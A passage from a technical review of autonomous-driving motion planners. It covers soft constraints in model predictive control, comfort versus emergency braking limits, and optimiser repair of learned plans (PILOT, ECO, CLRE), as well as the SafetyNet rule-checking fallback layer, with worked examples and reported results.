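The form of the penalty determines whether the best plan exceeds a limit when it doesn't have to. Suppose that exceeding the limit by $s$ would reduce the rest of the cost by $10s$. With a linear penalty $\rho s$ and any $\rho$ above 10, the best choice is $s=0$. Such a penalty is called exact, meaning that the best plan meets every limit whenever some plan can. Later work commonly cites *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) for this method. With a squared penalty $\rho s^2$,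 the best choice is $s=5/\rho$, so the plan always exceeds the limit slightly.

The right weight is not obvious, even for a linear penalty. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that exactness may be lost if the weight is too small, but that a large weight can also be harmful. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, chose squared penalties because their solver ran more reliably with them, and accepted small violations even of safety rules as a result.

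The number of slack variables also matters. *Friction-Adaptive Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses one per time step for all its soft limits, so the penalty depends only on the largest violation at that step. This saves computing time, but once one limit is violated, the others can be violated by up to the same scaled amount without increasing the penalty.

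### Stopping from 10 m/s

Treating comfort limits as hard constraints can make a safe stop impossible. A car at speed $v$ that brakes at a constant $b$ stops in $v^2/2b$ metres. If a jerk limit applies, braking has to build up gradually, which lengthens the stop. The table gives the stopping distances from 10 m/s for a car that is not yet braking.

| Braking limit | Jerk limit | Stopping distance |
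|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | none | 16.7 m |
| 4.05 m/s² | none | 12.3 m |
| 8 m/s² | none | 6.3 m |
| 4.05 m/s² | 4.13 m/s³ | 17.1 m |
| 3 m/s² | 0.5 m/s³ | about 42 m |

The limits of 4.05 m/s² and 4.13 m/s³ are comfort thresholds from *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The 8 m/s² is an illustrative value for hard braking on a dry road. Each tenth of a second of delay before braking adds a metre to the stopping distance.

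The last row shows how strict a jerk limit of 0.5 m/s³ is. Braking needs 6 seconds to build up to 3 m/s². In that time the car loses 9 m/s and travels

$$10\times6-\frac{0.5\times6^3}{6}=42\text{ m},$$

and it needs another 0.2 metres to lose the last 1 m/s. Even this is optimistic. The constraints don't allow a negative speed, so the plan has to release the brake gradually before the car stops. The stop then takes about 45 metres and 8.9 seconds, longer than the eight-second plan.

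These figures are based on a jerk limit of 0.5 m/s³, the unit Pulver and colleagues print. However, their formula limits the change in acceleration from one step to the next to 0.5, without multiplying the limit by $\Delta t$. With steps of 0.2 seconds, that would allow 2.5 m/s³ and a stop in about 22 metres. Eiras and colleagues do multiply by $\Delta t$, and their planner's average jerk was 0.43 m/s³, which is consistent with a limit of 0.5 m/s³.

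Suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead and there is no room to steer around them. Braking at 8 m/s² would stop the car 3.7 metres before the pedestrian. If braking were limited to 3 m/s², the car would hit them at 6.3 m/s. Adding the jerk limit would raise that to 9.7 m/s, because the car would hardly have slowed down. The comfort limits rule out the braking needed to avoid the collision, so the optimiser has no acceptable plan to return. Training data generated by this optimiser would also contain no examples of harder braking.

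*Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2021) distinguishes between the shortest possible stopping distance and the distance needed for a comfortable stop. Braking cannot prevent a collision if the obstacle is closer than the first distance, and comfortable braking is enough if it is beyond the second. Between the two, stopping in time requires braking harder than a hard comfort limit allows. With 8 m/s² as the physical limit and the limits of Eiras and colleagues taken literally, this zone extends from 6.3 to at least 42 metres.

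Comfort limits usually describe ordinary driving, and sources disagree about them. *Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* (2021) classifies jerk of up to 1 m/s³ as comfortable and up to 2 m/s³ as acceptable, well below the 4.13 m/s³ in the table. Rothenhäusler's *Comfort by Construction* (2026) uses driver profiles that allow stronger braking than acceleration, because people tolerate braking better. nuPlan's comfort bounds come from ordinary human driving. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a correct emergency stop often violates such bounds, and that a car can satisfy them all by barely moving.

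### Emergency limits and ranked constraints

The simplest remedy is to have two limits, a soft one for comfort and a hard one for emergencies. Hajieghrary and colleagues set the soft limit on braking at 3 m/s² and the hard limit at 5 m/s². A car travelling at 10 m/s would then need at least 10 metres to stop. The hard limit still excludes the hardest braking that a dry road allows.

The jerk limit needs the same treatment. If it stayed hard at 0.5 m/s³, raising the braking limit from 3 to 8 m/s² would shorten the 42-metre stop by less than a centimetre, because the car would have almost stopped by the time its braking reached 3 m/s². Eiras and colleagues note that their formulation allows different jerk limits for braking and accelerating, but they used the same limit for both.

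When there are several soft limits, engineers also have to decide which to relax first. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares two trajectories by the most important rule that each violates. In its example, avoiding collisions ranks above keeping to the lane and the speed limit, which rank above comfort. A trajectory that leaves its lane is therefore better than one that hits something, even if the second is smoother.

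In *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems*, Quan, Jeddi and colleagues (2025) apply a ranking of this kind while the car drives. Collision avoidance always remains a hard constraint. If no plan meets every limit, their controller relaxes the jerk limit first, then the braking limit if necessary. In their simulation, a car approached a pedestrian at a crossing, and after 2.5 seconds the pedestrian's position suddenly changed by 1 metre. Relaxing the jerk limit alone didn't produce a feasible plan, so the controller also relaxed the braking limit, restored it about a second later, and stopped the car in time.

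Calculating how far to relax the limits takes an extra optimisation, so Quan and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the answer. Their safety proof assumes that the error in these estimates is bounded and that the pedestrian's movement doesn't depart too far from the prediction. Beyond that, the algorithm reports failure. The test was simple, with one pedestrian and a car that could only brake or accelerate. A related paper, *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (2025), describes a method in which the designer defines a mode for each combination of limits that may need relaxing, with two networks per mode. Five such limits could require up to 31 modes and 62 networks.

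Engineers can instead approximate a ranking by giving the slack variables very different weights. Hajieghrary and colleagues use $10^8$ for safety, $10^5$ for traffic rules, $10^2$ for comfort and 1 for efficiency. In 150 simulated scenarios based on recorded traffic, they compared the controller's compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules to that of a replay of the human drive. The ranked controller was 0.04 percentage points worse than the replay. Controllers that weighted everything equally were 0.91 points worse with a weight of $10^4$ and 1.03 points worse with $10^8$, so the order of the weights evidently mattered more than their size.

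However, weights can't guarantee the order of priority. With squared penalties, a safety violation of 0.01 receives the same penalty as a comfort violation of 10, so the optimiser may allow the safety violation to avoid the comfort one. To enforce a strict ranking, it could minimise safety violations first, hold them at that minimum, and then minimise the next group, but this means solving several optimisation problems for every plan.

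There is also a case for making collision avoidance a soft constraint, as Hajieghrary and colleagues do. If a van pulls out 5 metres ahead of a car at 10 m/s, braking at 8 m/s² can't prevent the collision but reduces the impact speed to 4.5 m/s. A hard constraint would rule out every plan, including braking. A soft constraint lets the planner still return a plan, although the plan with the least overlap doesn't necessarily cause the least injury.

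### What the formulation takes as given

A plan that satisfies every constraint is safe only if the optimiser's description of the scene is correct. In Eiras and colleagues' experiments, the planner had the exact position of every vehicle and a detailed map. On a road, if perception misses an object, the optimiser has no ellipse for it and treats the space it occupies as free.

The borders $b_l$ and $b_r$ also depend on an earlier decision about where the car may drive. Pulver and colleagues set them at the edges of the road, or at the edges of the lane if overtaking isn't allowed. If another program wrongly treats the oncoming lane as closed, the planner can't pass a parked lorry, and if it wrongly treats the lane as open, the planner may overtake on a blind bend. Many traffic rules are missing from the constraints and costs. Eiras and colleagues include no constraint for traffic lights,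 and the controller of Hajieghrary and colleagues has no term for 12 of the 25 rules they evaluate, including stop signs and giving way at crossings.

The shape of other road users is an approximation too. Hajieghrary and colleagues replace the ellipse with a minimum distance of 3 metres between the centres of two road users. At that distance, two cars 4.5 metres long, one behind the other, would overlap by 1.5 metres, and they acknowledge that their model doesn't fully cover long vehicles. Their controller relaxed this constraint on 2.5% of steps, but that figure is not a collision rate, because the constraint doesn't match the vehicles' real shapes.

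Predictions are probably the planner's weakest input. Eiras and colleagues assume that other vehicles keep their speed and follow their lane. If a car ahead is driving at 10 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², after two seconds it is 8 metres behind its predicted position, where the planner has placed the ellipse. Frequent replanning limits the error because each new plan starts from fresh observations, but their planner ran only once a second in these tests. The predictions also don't depend on the plan, so the optimiser can't represent a driver who slows down to let the ego vehicle in. Larger ellipses allow for more uncertainty, but in dense traffic they can block every gap. Safe-distance rules and worst-case predictions instead limit what the planner has to assume about other vehicles.

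## Repairing the network's plan with an optimiser

When engineers write planning as an optimisation problem, the vehicle's computer has to solve it several times a second. PILOT speeds this up with a warm start, which uses the network's trajectory as the optimiser's first guess. In solving the problem, the optimiser also repairs the network's mistakes.

### Why the problem is hard to solve quickly

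Driving problems are non-convex, which makes planning much harder. In a convex problem, the average of any two allowed plans is also allowed, and its penalty is no higher than the average of their penalties. A solver can then reach the best plan by making small improvements until none remain. In driving, the average of two paths around an obstacle can run straight into it.

Suppose an obstacle's centre is 0.5 metres to the right of the reference path, and the car's centre must stay at least 2 metres to one side of it while passing. If $y$ is the car's offset from the path, with left as positive, the allowed values are $y\ge1.5$ and $y\le-2.5$. With PILOT's weight on the offset, the penalty per step is $0.05\times1.5^2\approx0.11$ for passing on the left and 0.31 for passing on the right. A local solver improves a plan through small changes, so a plan that starts at $y=-3$ moves to $-2.5$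 and stops, because a small move to the left would break the constraint and a small move to the right would raise the penalty. The solver therefore doesn't reach the lower-penalty plan at $y=1.5$, which is 4 metres away.

A guess that goes straight through the obstacle can be worse. The constraint is equivalent to $((y+0.5)/2)^2\ge1$, and the left-hand side has zero slope at $y=-0.5$, the obstacle's centre. A solver that starts there gets no indication of which way to move, so it may fail to converge and stop without reaching any allowed plan.

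The number of alternatives grows quickly with traffic. If the car can pass each of ten obstacles on either side, there are 1,024 combinations, before counting the choice of going first or waiting. Finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022), from Five, the British company that developed PILOT, reports that, as a result, practical solvers may not converge, that convergence depends on the first guess, and that the solutions tend to be only locally optimal.

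### A slow expert and a fast optimiser

The expert in PILOT is the planner of Eiras and colleagues, which gets its first guess by solving an easier problem. Its first stage replaces the vehicle model and the constraints with linear approximations and adds whole-number variables, which can represent choices such as passing on the left (0) or on the right (1). The solver splits the problem into branches according to these choices and discards a branch once its lowest possible objective value exceeds that of a plan already found. The second stage uses the resulting plan as its first guess and solves the full nonlinear problem, so that the final trajectory is smooth and drivable.

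Most of the computing time goes into the first stage. Pulver and colleagues replaced that stage with a neural network and kept the second unchanged. They first trained the network on the two-stage planner's solutions to 20,604 planning problems from Town02, one of CARLA's maps, with up to 40 other vehicles. They then extended the data with a version of DAgger.

PILOT differs from ordinary DAgger in that, during this phase, the fast optimiser corrects each of the network's plans before the simulated car follows it. The added data therefore come from the situations that the complete system reaches, which are also the ones it will meet after deployment. They include few situations that only the uncorrected network would have caused, so the network would be poorly suited to driving without the optimiser.

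At runtime, each plan takes three steps:

1. The network receives the scene and returns the car's positions for the next eight seconds.
2. A short program calculates the speeds, headings, accelerations and steering angles that those positions imply, and cuts off values beyond the limits.
3. The optimiser starts from this trajectory and minimises the same cost as the expert, under the same constraints.

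The cost function has no term that penalises moving away from the network's trajectory. That trajectory affects the final plan only as the optimiser's starting point, so the optimiser can completely replace a bad proposal if it finds a better one.

### Speed and quality in CARLA

Pulver and colleagues tested PILOT on 1,000 planning problems from another map, Town01. These included moving traffic, parked vehicles to overtake, and junctions. PILOT and the two-stage planner both solved 962 of them. On those, PILOT took an average of 0.12 seconds per plan and the two-stage planner took 0.87. The network took 0.02 seconds to produce its guess, while the two-stage planner's first stage took 0.70. The second stage was also faster when it started from the network's guess, taking 0.10 seconds instead of 0.17.

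This sevenfold gain in speed came with only a small loss in plan quality. The average cost of the final plan was 0.58 for PILOT and 0.57 for the expert, a difference of about 2%, although the paper's text gives about 5%. Both averages exclude problems that either planner failed to solve, which were probably among the harder ones.

PILOT took 0.12 seconds per plan on average, which allows about eight plans a second, but a vehicle also has to cope with the slowest ones. The standard deviation was 0.15 seconds. Since times can't be negative, at least one plan must have taken about 0.3 seconds or longer to produce a spread that large. A car at 10 m/s travels 3 metres in 0.3 seconds.

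The network alone broke the constraints more often than PILOT did. The largest gap was in kinematic feasibility, the requirement that a car could drive the trajectory. Training a network on squared distance does little to prevent this fault. If one position is 5 centimetres too far forward and the rest are correct, the error adds almost nothing to the loss. But with points 0.2 seconds apart, it makes the implied acceleration wrong by 1.25 m/s² at the preceding point and by −2.5 m/s² at the point itself. The change between those two points is a jerk of almost 19 m/s³, many times the comfort limit. The optimiser removes such errors because its vehicle model links every position to the one before.

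### How much the network's guess helps

Pulver and colleagues also started the optimiser from simple guesses to test whether it needs a network. The table gives the change in the second stage's time and in the final plan's cost, both relative to starting from the expert's first stage. These two columns cover only problems that both the expert and the given method solved.

| First guess | Change in optimisation time | Change in cost | Converged |
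|---|---|---|---|
| All positions, headings and speeds zero | +0.66 s | +9.3% | 89.5% |
| Constant acceleration | +0.44 s | −0.1% | 91.7% |
| Constant deceleration | +0.35 s | +8.9% | 95.3% |
| Constant velocity | +0.18 s | +2.9% | 95.3% |
| Network (PILOT) | −0.07 s | +2.3% | 96.8% |
| Expert's first stage | 0 | 0 | 99.2% |

According to the paper, the convergence rates are shares of the problems that the expert solved. But the expert's own rate would then be 100%, and the reported rate is lower, so they are probably shares of all 1,000 problems. If so, the optimiser failed on 32 problems when it started from the network's guess, 47 from constant velocity and 8 from the expert's first stage. The network's guess therefore led to only 15 fewer failures than constant velocity, and to four times as many as the expert's first stage, which the network replaced.

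The clearer benefit is speed. The network makes planning about seven times faster than the expert, which takes 0.87 seconds. However, it is only about three times faster than planning from a constant-velocity guess, which would take roughly 0.35 seconds in total because the guess takes practically no time to compute.

Training the network directly to help the solver might produce better guesses. PILOT's loss measures only the distance to the expert's trajectory, and two guesses at the same distance can be very different starting points if one runs through a parked car. *π-MPPI* (2025), a method for controlling fixed-wing aircraft, instead includes the solver's steps in training. Its loss is lower for guesses from which those steps converge quickly, and it needs no expert solutions.

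A network can also supply several guesses, so the result doesn't depend on just one. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) cites a driving planner that takes different possible manoeuvres from a motion-prediction network and uses them to escape local minima in fast-changing traffic. It also notes that few learned warm starts have been designed for unknown environments where the vehicle relies only on its own sensors.

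### Protection in unfamiliar situations

Pulver and colleagues present the optimiser as protection against the network's failures in out-of-distribution situations. The optimiser enforces the same limits whatever the network proposes, and those limits don't depend on the network's training data. If the optimiser converges, the plan satisfies every constraint, including the collision constraint for every road user in the scene description.

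The guarantee applies only if the optimiser converges, and Hawasly and colleagues acknowledge that PILOT's optimiser may not do so within its time budget. If 3.2% of plans failed independently, a planner running eight times a second would fail about every four seconds, but failures would probably cluster in difficult scenes. The car could often follow its previous eight-second plan while the optimiser tried again, though that plan is least reliable when something unexpected has just happened. Pulver and colleagues don't specify this or any other fallback.

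The experiment also doesn't show how PILOT behaves in unfamiliar situations. Town01 was new to the network, but the simulator was the same and the tasks were ordinary. Pulver and colleagues didn't design the tests to be out-of-distribution, and they don't compare convergence in familiar and unfamiliar scenes. They report results for the constraints on individual plans, but no collision rate for whole drives.

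The optimiser could well converge less often where the network is wrong. On the fully blocked road in Fail2Drive, a network that plans to continue at full speed gives the optimiser a first guess that passes through several forbidden ellipses, assuming the perception software reports the trucks correctly. If the trucks are far enough away, a plan that stops in time exists, but the optimiser would have to change most of the trajectory to reach it. A first guess with constant deceleration would be much closer to that plan. PILOT's comfort limits require at least 42 metres for a stop from 10 m/s. If the trucks are nearer than that, no allowed plan exists, so a better first guess wouldn't help.

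The optimiser can also converge to a poor local solution. If the network's plan swerves towards the narrow side of an obstacle, the optimiser may return a plan that passes with just enough room, even though the other side has plenty of space. This plan satisfies every constraint and is riskier only because predictions and measurements can be slightly wrong. The cost doesn't account for these errors unless engineers have enlarged the ellipses.

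The optimiser still solved 89.5% of the problems when it started from an all-zero guess, which gives some idea of how it would perform with a useless network, though it was slower and reached worse objective values. This suggests that the optimiser provides most of the protection in ordinary scenes and that the network mainly makes it fast enough. But a confident wrong guess could be harder to repair than an all-zero one, and nobody has measured that for PILOT. Engineers could reduce the risk by also starting the optimiser from constant deceleration or from the previous plan, and keeping the result with the best objective value that meets all the limits. With enough processors, these searches can run at the same time.

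### Correcting only the next half-second

An earlier design made the optimiser faster by shortening its plan. In *A Fast Integrated Planning and Control Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to imitate an optimiser that planned 30 steps, or three seconds, ahead. The network returned only the first five positions of that plan. A second optimiser then planned just half a second ahead, keeping as close to these positions as the constraints on collisions and the vehicle's motion allowed. It took 0.077 seconds in the worst case.

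The constraints therefore covered only the next half-second, and a plan can avoid collisions for that long and still make a later one unavoidable. In the paper's simulation, a one-tenth-scale car had a top speed of 1 m/s and could brake at 1 m/s², so it needed one second to stop from top speed. If it starts braking at that speed 40 centimetres from an obstacle, it covers 37.5 centimetres in the first half-second without a collision, but it is then still moving at 0.5 m/s with only 2.5 centimetres in which to stop.

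The network was supposed to give the short-horizon optimiser foresight. In an overtaking test without the network, the optimiser braked sharply when it was already too close to the car in front, and repeatedly hit the kerb. But adding the network made the system depend on the network being right. In one test, the initial training data contained too few examples of driving straight, and the car left its path and hit the kerb, even though the short-horizon optimiser was apparently running. After further training on the situations the network had reached, the car drove straight.

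Pulver and colleagues criticise Sun and colleagues' optimiser for depending on the network's positions. Its cost function keeps it close to those positions, which are its only source of information about what comes after the half-second it covers. PILOT's optimiser covers the full eight seconds and has its own goal. Its collision constraints therefore apply to an obstacle well before the car has to start braking, but the larger problem takes longer to solve and the optimiser more often fails to converge.

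### Training on the constraints

One could try to avoid the runtime optimiser by building the constraints into training. In Constrained Policy Net, a method that Zhan, Li and colleagues proposed in 2017, the network learns from the optimisation problem instead of from an expert's solutions. If $\tau_\theta$ is the trajectory that the network returns and each limit has the form $g_i(\tau)\le0$, such a loss can be written as

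$$\mathcal L(\theta)=J(\tau_\theta)+\sum_i\lambda_i\max\big(0,\,g_i(\tau_\theta)\big).$$

The loss penalises a plan in proportion to how far it breaks a limit. This adds the collision term that behaviour cloning lacks, without requiring a slow expert to label the training data.

Pulver and colleagues implemented this method for comparison and found it hard to train. The limits have different units, so metres of overlap have to be balanced against radians of steering, and the weights $\lambda_i$ have to be large enough to outweigh the progress term. Training failed on the full CARLA problems, so they used a simpler set, with at most three stationary vehicles on a straight road, and introduced the constraints one after another. Even then, the trained network broke limits on kinematics, collisions and comfort. PILOT's optimiser converged on 99.4% of the same test problems.

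The comparison is not quite neutral, because Pulver and colleagues implemented the competing method themselves, and someone more experienced with it might have obtained better results. Even with more skilful training, though, the loss would still penalise violations only on average over the training problems, and nothing would check the limits when the network is given a new problem. In an unfamiliar situation, the network is as unreliable at satisfying the constraints as it is at everything else it has learned.

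### Guiding a diffusion planner

A diffusion planner offers another place to intervene, because a program can influence each of the steps that turn noise into a trajectory. Engineers define an energy $\mathcal E$, which is high for undesirable trajectories, for example those that are too fast. Guidance then aims to draw plans from

$$p(\tau)\propto q(\tau)\,e^{-\beta\mathcal E(\tau)},$$

where $q$ is the distribution that the planner learned and $\beta$ sets the strength of the guidance. The planner needs no retraining, and engineers can change the energy at any time.

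The energy is defined for finished trajectories, but the early steps work on something that is mostly noise. Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* that the exact correction for those steps is intractable. Some methods estimate it with an additional trained network, which takes too long for a planner that runs 10 to 20 times a second. Others use approximations that are usually reliable only near the end, when the general shape of the manoeuvre is settled.

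Pal and colleagues propose applying the energy to an estimate of the finished trajectory at every noise level. From a noisy trajectory, the network first estimates the clean trajectory $\hat\tau$. The program then repeats the update

$$\tau\leftarrow\tau-\eta\nabla\left[\frac{\lVert\tau-\hat\tau\rVert^2}{2r^2}+\beta\,\mathcal E(\tau)\right]+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\varepsilon$$

several times. The first term in the brackets keeps the trajectory near the network's estimate, the second lowers its energy, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The step size is $\eta$, and $r$ determines how far the trajectory may move from the estimate. Finally, the program adds a smaller amount of noise than before and lets the network continue from there. This last part matters because the energy update can leave a jittery trajectory, which the network then smooths. It also allows later steps to correct large errors made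 in earlier ones.

The paper demonstrates the method on a single goal, a target speed. The guided trajectory was shorter, and therefore slower, than the unguided one. The paper leaves collision avoidance and quantitative tests to future work. It does measure the effects of a simpler form of guidance, which was used to make another vehicle cut in and brake in front of the planner. In 25 selected scenes, this raised the rate of collisions caused by the ego vehicle from 4% to 23% for one planner and 26% for another. Guidance can evidently change driving a great deal, but these results don't show that it can make driving safer.

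Even perfect guidance would not be a hard constraint. Suppose that in an unfamiliar scene the planner gives 99% probability to plans that collide and 1% to plans that stop. If colliding plans have an energy of 1, stopping plans an energy of 0 and $\beta=5$, guidance lowers the share of colliding plans only to 40%. A larger $\beta$ would lower that share further, but no value of $\beta$ can produce a stop if the learned distribution gives stopping zero probability. An optimiser does not have this limit, because it can construct a manoeuvre that appears nowhere in the training data.

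Generation and optimisation can also alternate. In *Unified Generation-Refinement Planning* (2025), which deals with robots moving among people, an optimiser refines a generated plan, and the next round of generation starts from a noisy version of the refined plan instead of from pure noise. Adding only a little noise keeps consecutive plans consistent, while adding more lets the generator explore alternatives when the scene has changed.

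### Repairing the shape of the plan

Recent work on end-to-end networks confirms that undrivable trajectories, the most obvious fault in PILOT's network, affect closed-loop driving. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) studied VaVAM, a network that generates plans from camera images. In one set of simulated drives, 44% of the points in its plans implied an acceleration, jerk or turning motion beyond fixed limits. Most of these violations were in the middle of the plan. Overlaps between the planned position and another road user followed a similar pattern, occurring at 1.2% of first points, 8.2% of points 2.5 seconds ahead and 3.5% of end points.

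Their method, ECO, therefore leaves the plan's end point where it is. It also fixes the car's current position and two recent ones, so the new plan continues the car's current motion. Between these fixed points, an optimiser reduces abrupt changes in speed and heading, penalises sharp turns, and lightly penalises moving away from the network's plan. This takes a median of 21 milliseconds. The problem has no constraints for obstacles or road edges, which is one reason it is much quicker to solve than PILOT's.

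Zhang and colleagues tested ECO on 185 scenes in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images from recorded drives. HUGSIM's score combines route completion with collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort. All values in the table are percentages, and higher is better.

| Network | Overall score, without → with ECO | No-collision score | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|
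| VaVAM | 18.1 → 31.0 | 52 → 54 | 14 → 97 |
| UniAD | 26.8 → 32.4 | 69 → 72 | 72 → 100 |
| Latent TransFuser | 17.9 → 20.7 | 44 → 38 | 100 → 100 |
| VAD | 15.7 → 17.4 | 55 → 52 | 100 → 100 |
| DrivoR | 34.6 → 36.2 | 63 → 62 | 97 → 96 |

The overall score rose for every network, but the no-collision score fell for three of the five. Smoothing a plan without taking other road users into account carries this risk, since a swerve that looks like an error may be how the network avoids a cyclist. Much of VaVAM's improvement was in comfort, but it also improved in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator whose score ignores comfort. There, ECO raised VaVAM's score from 11.0 to 24.5 with the default controller and lowered the share of scenes with an at-fault collision from 18.0% to 15.2%. The share in which the car left the road rose slightly, from 28.0% to 29.7%.

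The effect was also much smaller in the harder scenes, where a safety layer is needed most. VaVAM gained 36 points on HUGSIM's easy scenes and 16 on the medium ones, but only 1 on the hard scenes and 3 on the extreme ones, where other drivers behave aggressively. ECO preserves the trajectory's end point, so it can't add a stop that the network didn't plan. If the network planned to drive into the trucks blocking the road, ECO would smooth the trajectory but wouldn't prevent the collision. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that a separate safety layer may still be necessary.

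### Refining from several first guesses

*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CLRE, a system that refines the three-second plan of an existing network without retraining it. Its optimiser rewards plans for staying near the network's plan and making progress along the route, and penalises them for coming close to the predicted positions of other road users. To avoid depending on one local solution, the optimiser starts from eight different guesses, including following the network, braking, driving on and steering to one side. It also starts from the previous plan when one is available.

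Unlike PILOT, CLRE penalises collisions during optimisation and applies a hard limit afterwards, rejecting every candidate that comes within 5 centimetres of another road user's predicted outline. The car follows the best-scoring remaining candidate. If none remains, it follows the centre line of its route at its current speed. In either case, a forward radar can slow the car or trigger full braking, independently of the network's predictions.

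On the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, with VAD as the network, CLRE had these results:

| Measure | VAD alone | VAD with CLRE |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 42.3 | 55.9 |
| Average share of route completed | 55.7% | 71.5% |
| Success rate | 20.9% | 28.6% |
| Collisions | 117 | 97 |
| Collisions per kilometre | 8.2 | 5.6 |

The improvement is substantial, but the repaired planner still failed on more than 70% of the routes. Much of the gain came from getting the car to move. On one route, VAD's plan kept the car at the starting point, while CLRE completed the route. When Hu and colleagues removed the reward for progress in a test on 36 routes, collisions fell from 10 to 2, but average route completion fell from 75% to 58%. An optimiser can therefore also make the car leave a place where the network had kept it safely stopped.

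When Hu and colleagues removed the collision check on the same 36 routes, the number of collisions rose from 10 to 17, although the car drove almost exactly as far. When they instead removed the execution layer, which contains the radar functions and smoother braking, it rose to 16. VAD alone had no such radar, so some of the improvement in the main comparison comes from the extra sensor rather than from optimisation.

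CLRE's results also show that the plan a local search selects can depend on when the search stops. Each search runs for a fixed number of iterations, and doubling that number changed the selected plan in 52% of cases. This had limited practical effect, because the largest differences were usually at the end of the plan and the first point the car would follow typically moved by only 14 millimetres. The number of iterations hardly affected whether the optimiser found an acceptable plan, but the predictions had a much larger effect. With only the most likely prediction for each road user, the optimiser found no acceptable plan in 11.2% of cases. When the check included every prediction with a probability of at least 10%, this rose to 22.6%, so Hu and colleagues kept the less cautious version.

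CLRE is not yet fast enough for a vehicle. On a powerful desktop computer, VAD takes 132 milliseconds to produce a plan, and CLRE adds another 100. The simulator pauses during this computation, so the delay does not affect the reported scores, but a real car moving at 10 m/s would travel 2.3 metres before it received the plan. Hu and colleagues expect to shorten the delay by running the independent searches in parallel on a graphics processor.

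## Checking the plan and replacing it

An optimiser changes a plan until it meets the limits, but it doesn't always find such a plan in time. A simpler safety layer tests the plan against a list of rules without changing it. If the plan passes, the vehicle follows it; otherwise, the layer discards it and chooses another.

### The tests in SafetyNet

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, built a layer of this kind at Level 5, a self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet. Their planner was a network trained on 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco, with some of the recordings altered to show recoveries. The layer behind it applies three groups of tests:

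- **Dynamics.** At every point of the plan, the jerk, the acceleration (forwards and sideways), the curvature and the rate of steering must stay within limits measured on the real vehicle. In practice, the team usually set lower limits on jerk and acceleration, to keep the ride comfortable.
- **Traffic rules.** The plan must not run a red light or a stop sign, take another driver's right of way, or leave the drivable surface.
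- **Collisions.** The plan must not overlap the predicted position of any other road user. It must also keep a minimum distance, time to collision and time gap.

One failed test is enough to reject the plan. The layer then generates candidates that follow the lane. Some hold a speed, some keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, and some make an emergency stop. It applies the same tests to all of them and chooses the passing candidate $\tau^i$ that is closest to the network's plan $\bar\tau$:

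$$\tau=\arg\min_{\tau^i}\lVert\bar\tau-\tau^i\rVert_2.$$

Choosing the passing candidate closest to the network's plan keeps the change small, but it ignores any safety beyond what the tests require. If the network plans to drive into a stopped bus, and candidates that stop 1 metre and 2 metres behind it both pass, the layer chooses the 1-metre gap because it is closer to the original plan. The emergency stops also have to pass the tests, and Vitelli and colleagues don't specify what the car does if every candidate fails.

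### Fewer collisions, more passive driving

Vitelli and colleagues simulated 25-second scenes from 80 hours of recordings kept out of training. Other road users followed their recorded paths but could slow down to avoid a collision. The table gives events per 1,000 simulated miles.

| Event | Definition | Network alone | With the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Within 5 cm of a road boundary, obstacle or road user | 91.5 | 4.6 |
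| Close call | Within 25 cm of a road user, under 1.5 s to a collision, or a time gap under 1 s | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Harsh braking | Jerk below −5 m/s³ | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passive driving | More than 5 m/s slower than the human, and behind the human's position | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The network alone had a collision about every 11 miles, compared with about every 217 miles with the layer. That is still far too short a distance for a real vehicle, although the count includes near touches of the kerb. Braking also improved, partly because the tests reject plans with too much jerk.

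Passive driving, meaning driving much more slowly than the human, rose by 29.5%. The layer added 63 stretches of it for every 87 collisions it prevented. Vitelli and colleagues consider this a necessary trade-off, which seems reasonable when the network alone crashes every 11 miles. But the trade-off gets worse as the network improves, because there are fewer collisions left to prevent while a cautious rule can keep rejecting good plans. The measure also misses milder hesitation, such as driving 3 m/s slower than necessary.

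The team then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board, which is too short a distance to estimate a collision rate. The fallback controlled the car for about 7.9% of the driving time.

### What more training data improved

Vitelli and colleagues also trained the network on smaller amounts of data. Increasing the data from 5 to 50 hours reduced the network's average open-loop error four seconds ahead from 2.52 to 1.53 metres, but increasing it from 150 to 300 hours reduced the error only from 1.22 to 1.18 metres.

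Networks trained on less than 50 hours of data were unstable in closed loop without the layer. They often collided or left the route, and some never moved. More data improved both safety and comfort, but collisions fell only slowly, and passive driving eventually stopped becoming less common. Vitelli and colleagues attribute this plateau to causal confusion, which more recordings of the same kind don't reliably fix.

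With the layer switched on, collisions were close to zero regardless of the amount of training data. Engineers can therefore test an immature network during development, before it is safe on its own. The layer doesn't make that network a good driver, and would presumably have to replace its plans much more often than a mature network's.

The rejected plans also helped the team find faults in the network. The network cut corners too closely and treated large vehicles, such as buses, as though they were as short as cars. Near traffic lights, it sometimes failed to give way to oncoming vehicles. Vitelli and colleagues attribute this failure to the altered recordings.

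### A failure that the tests allowed

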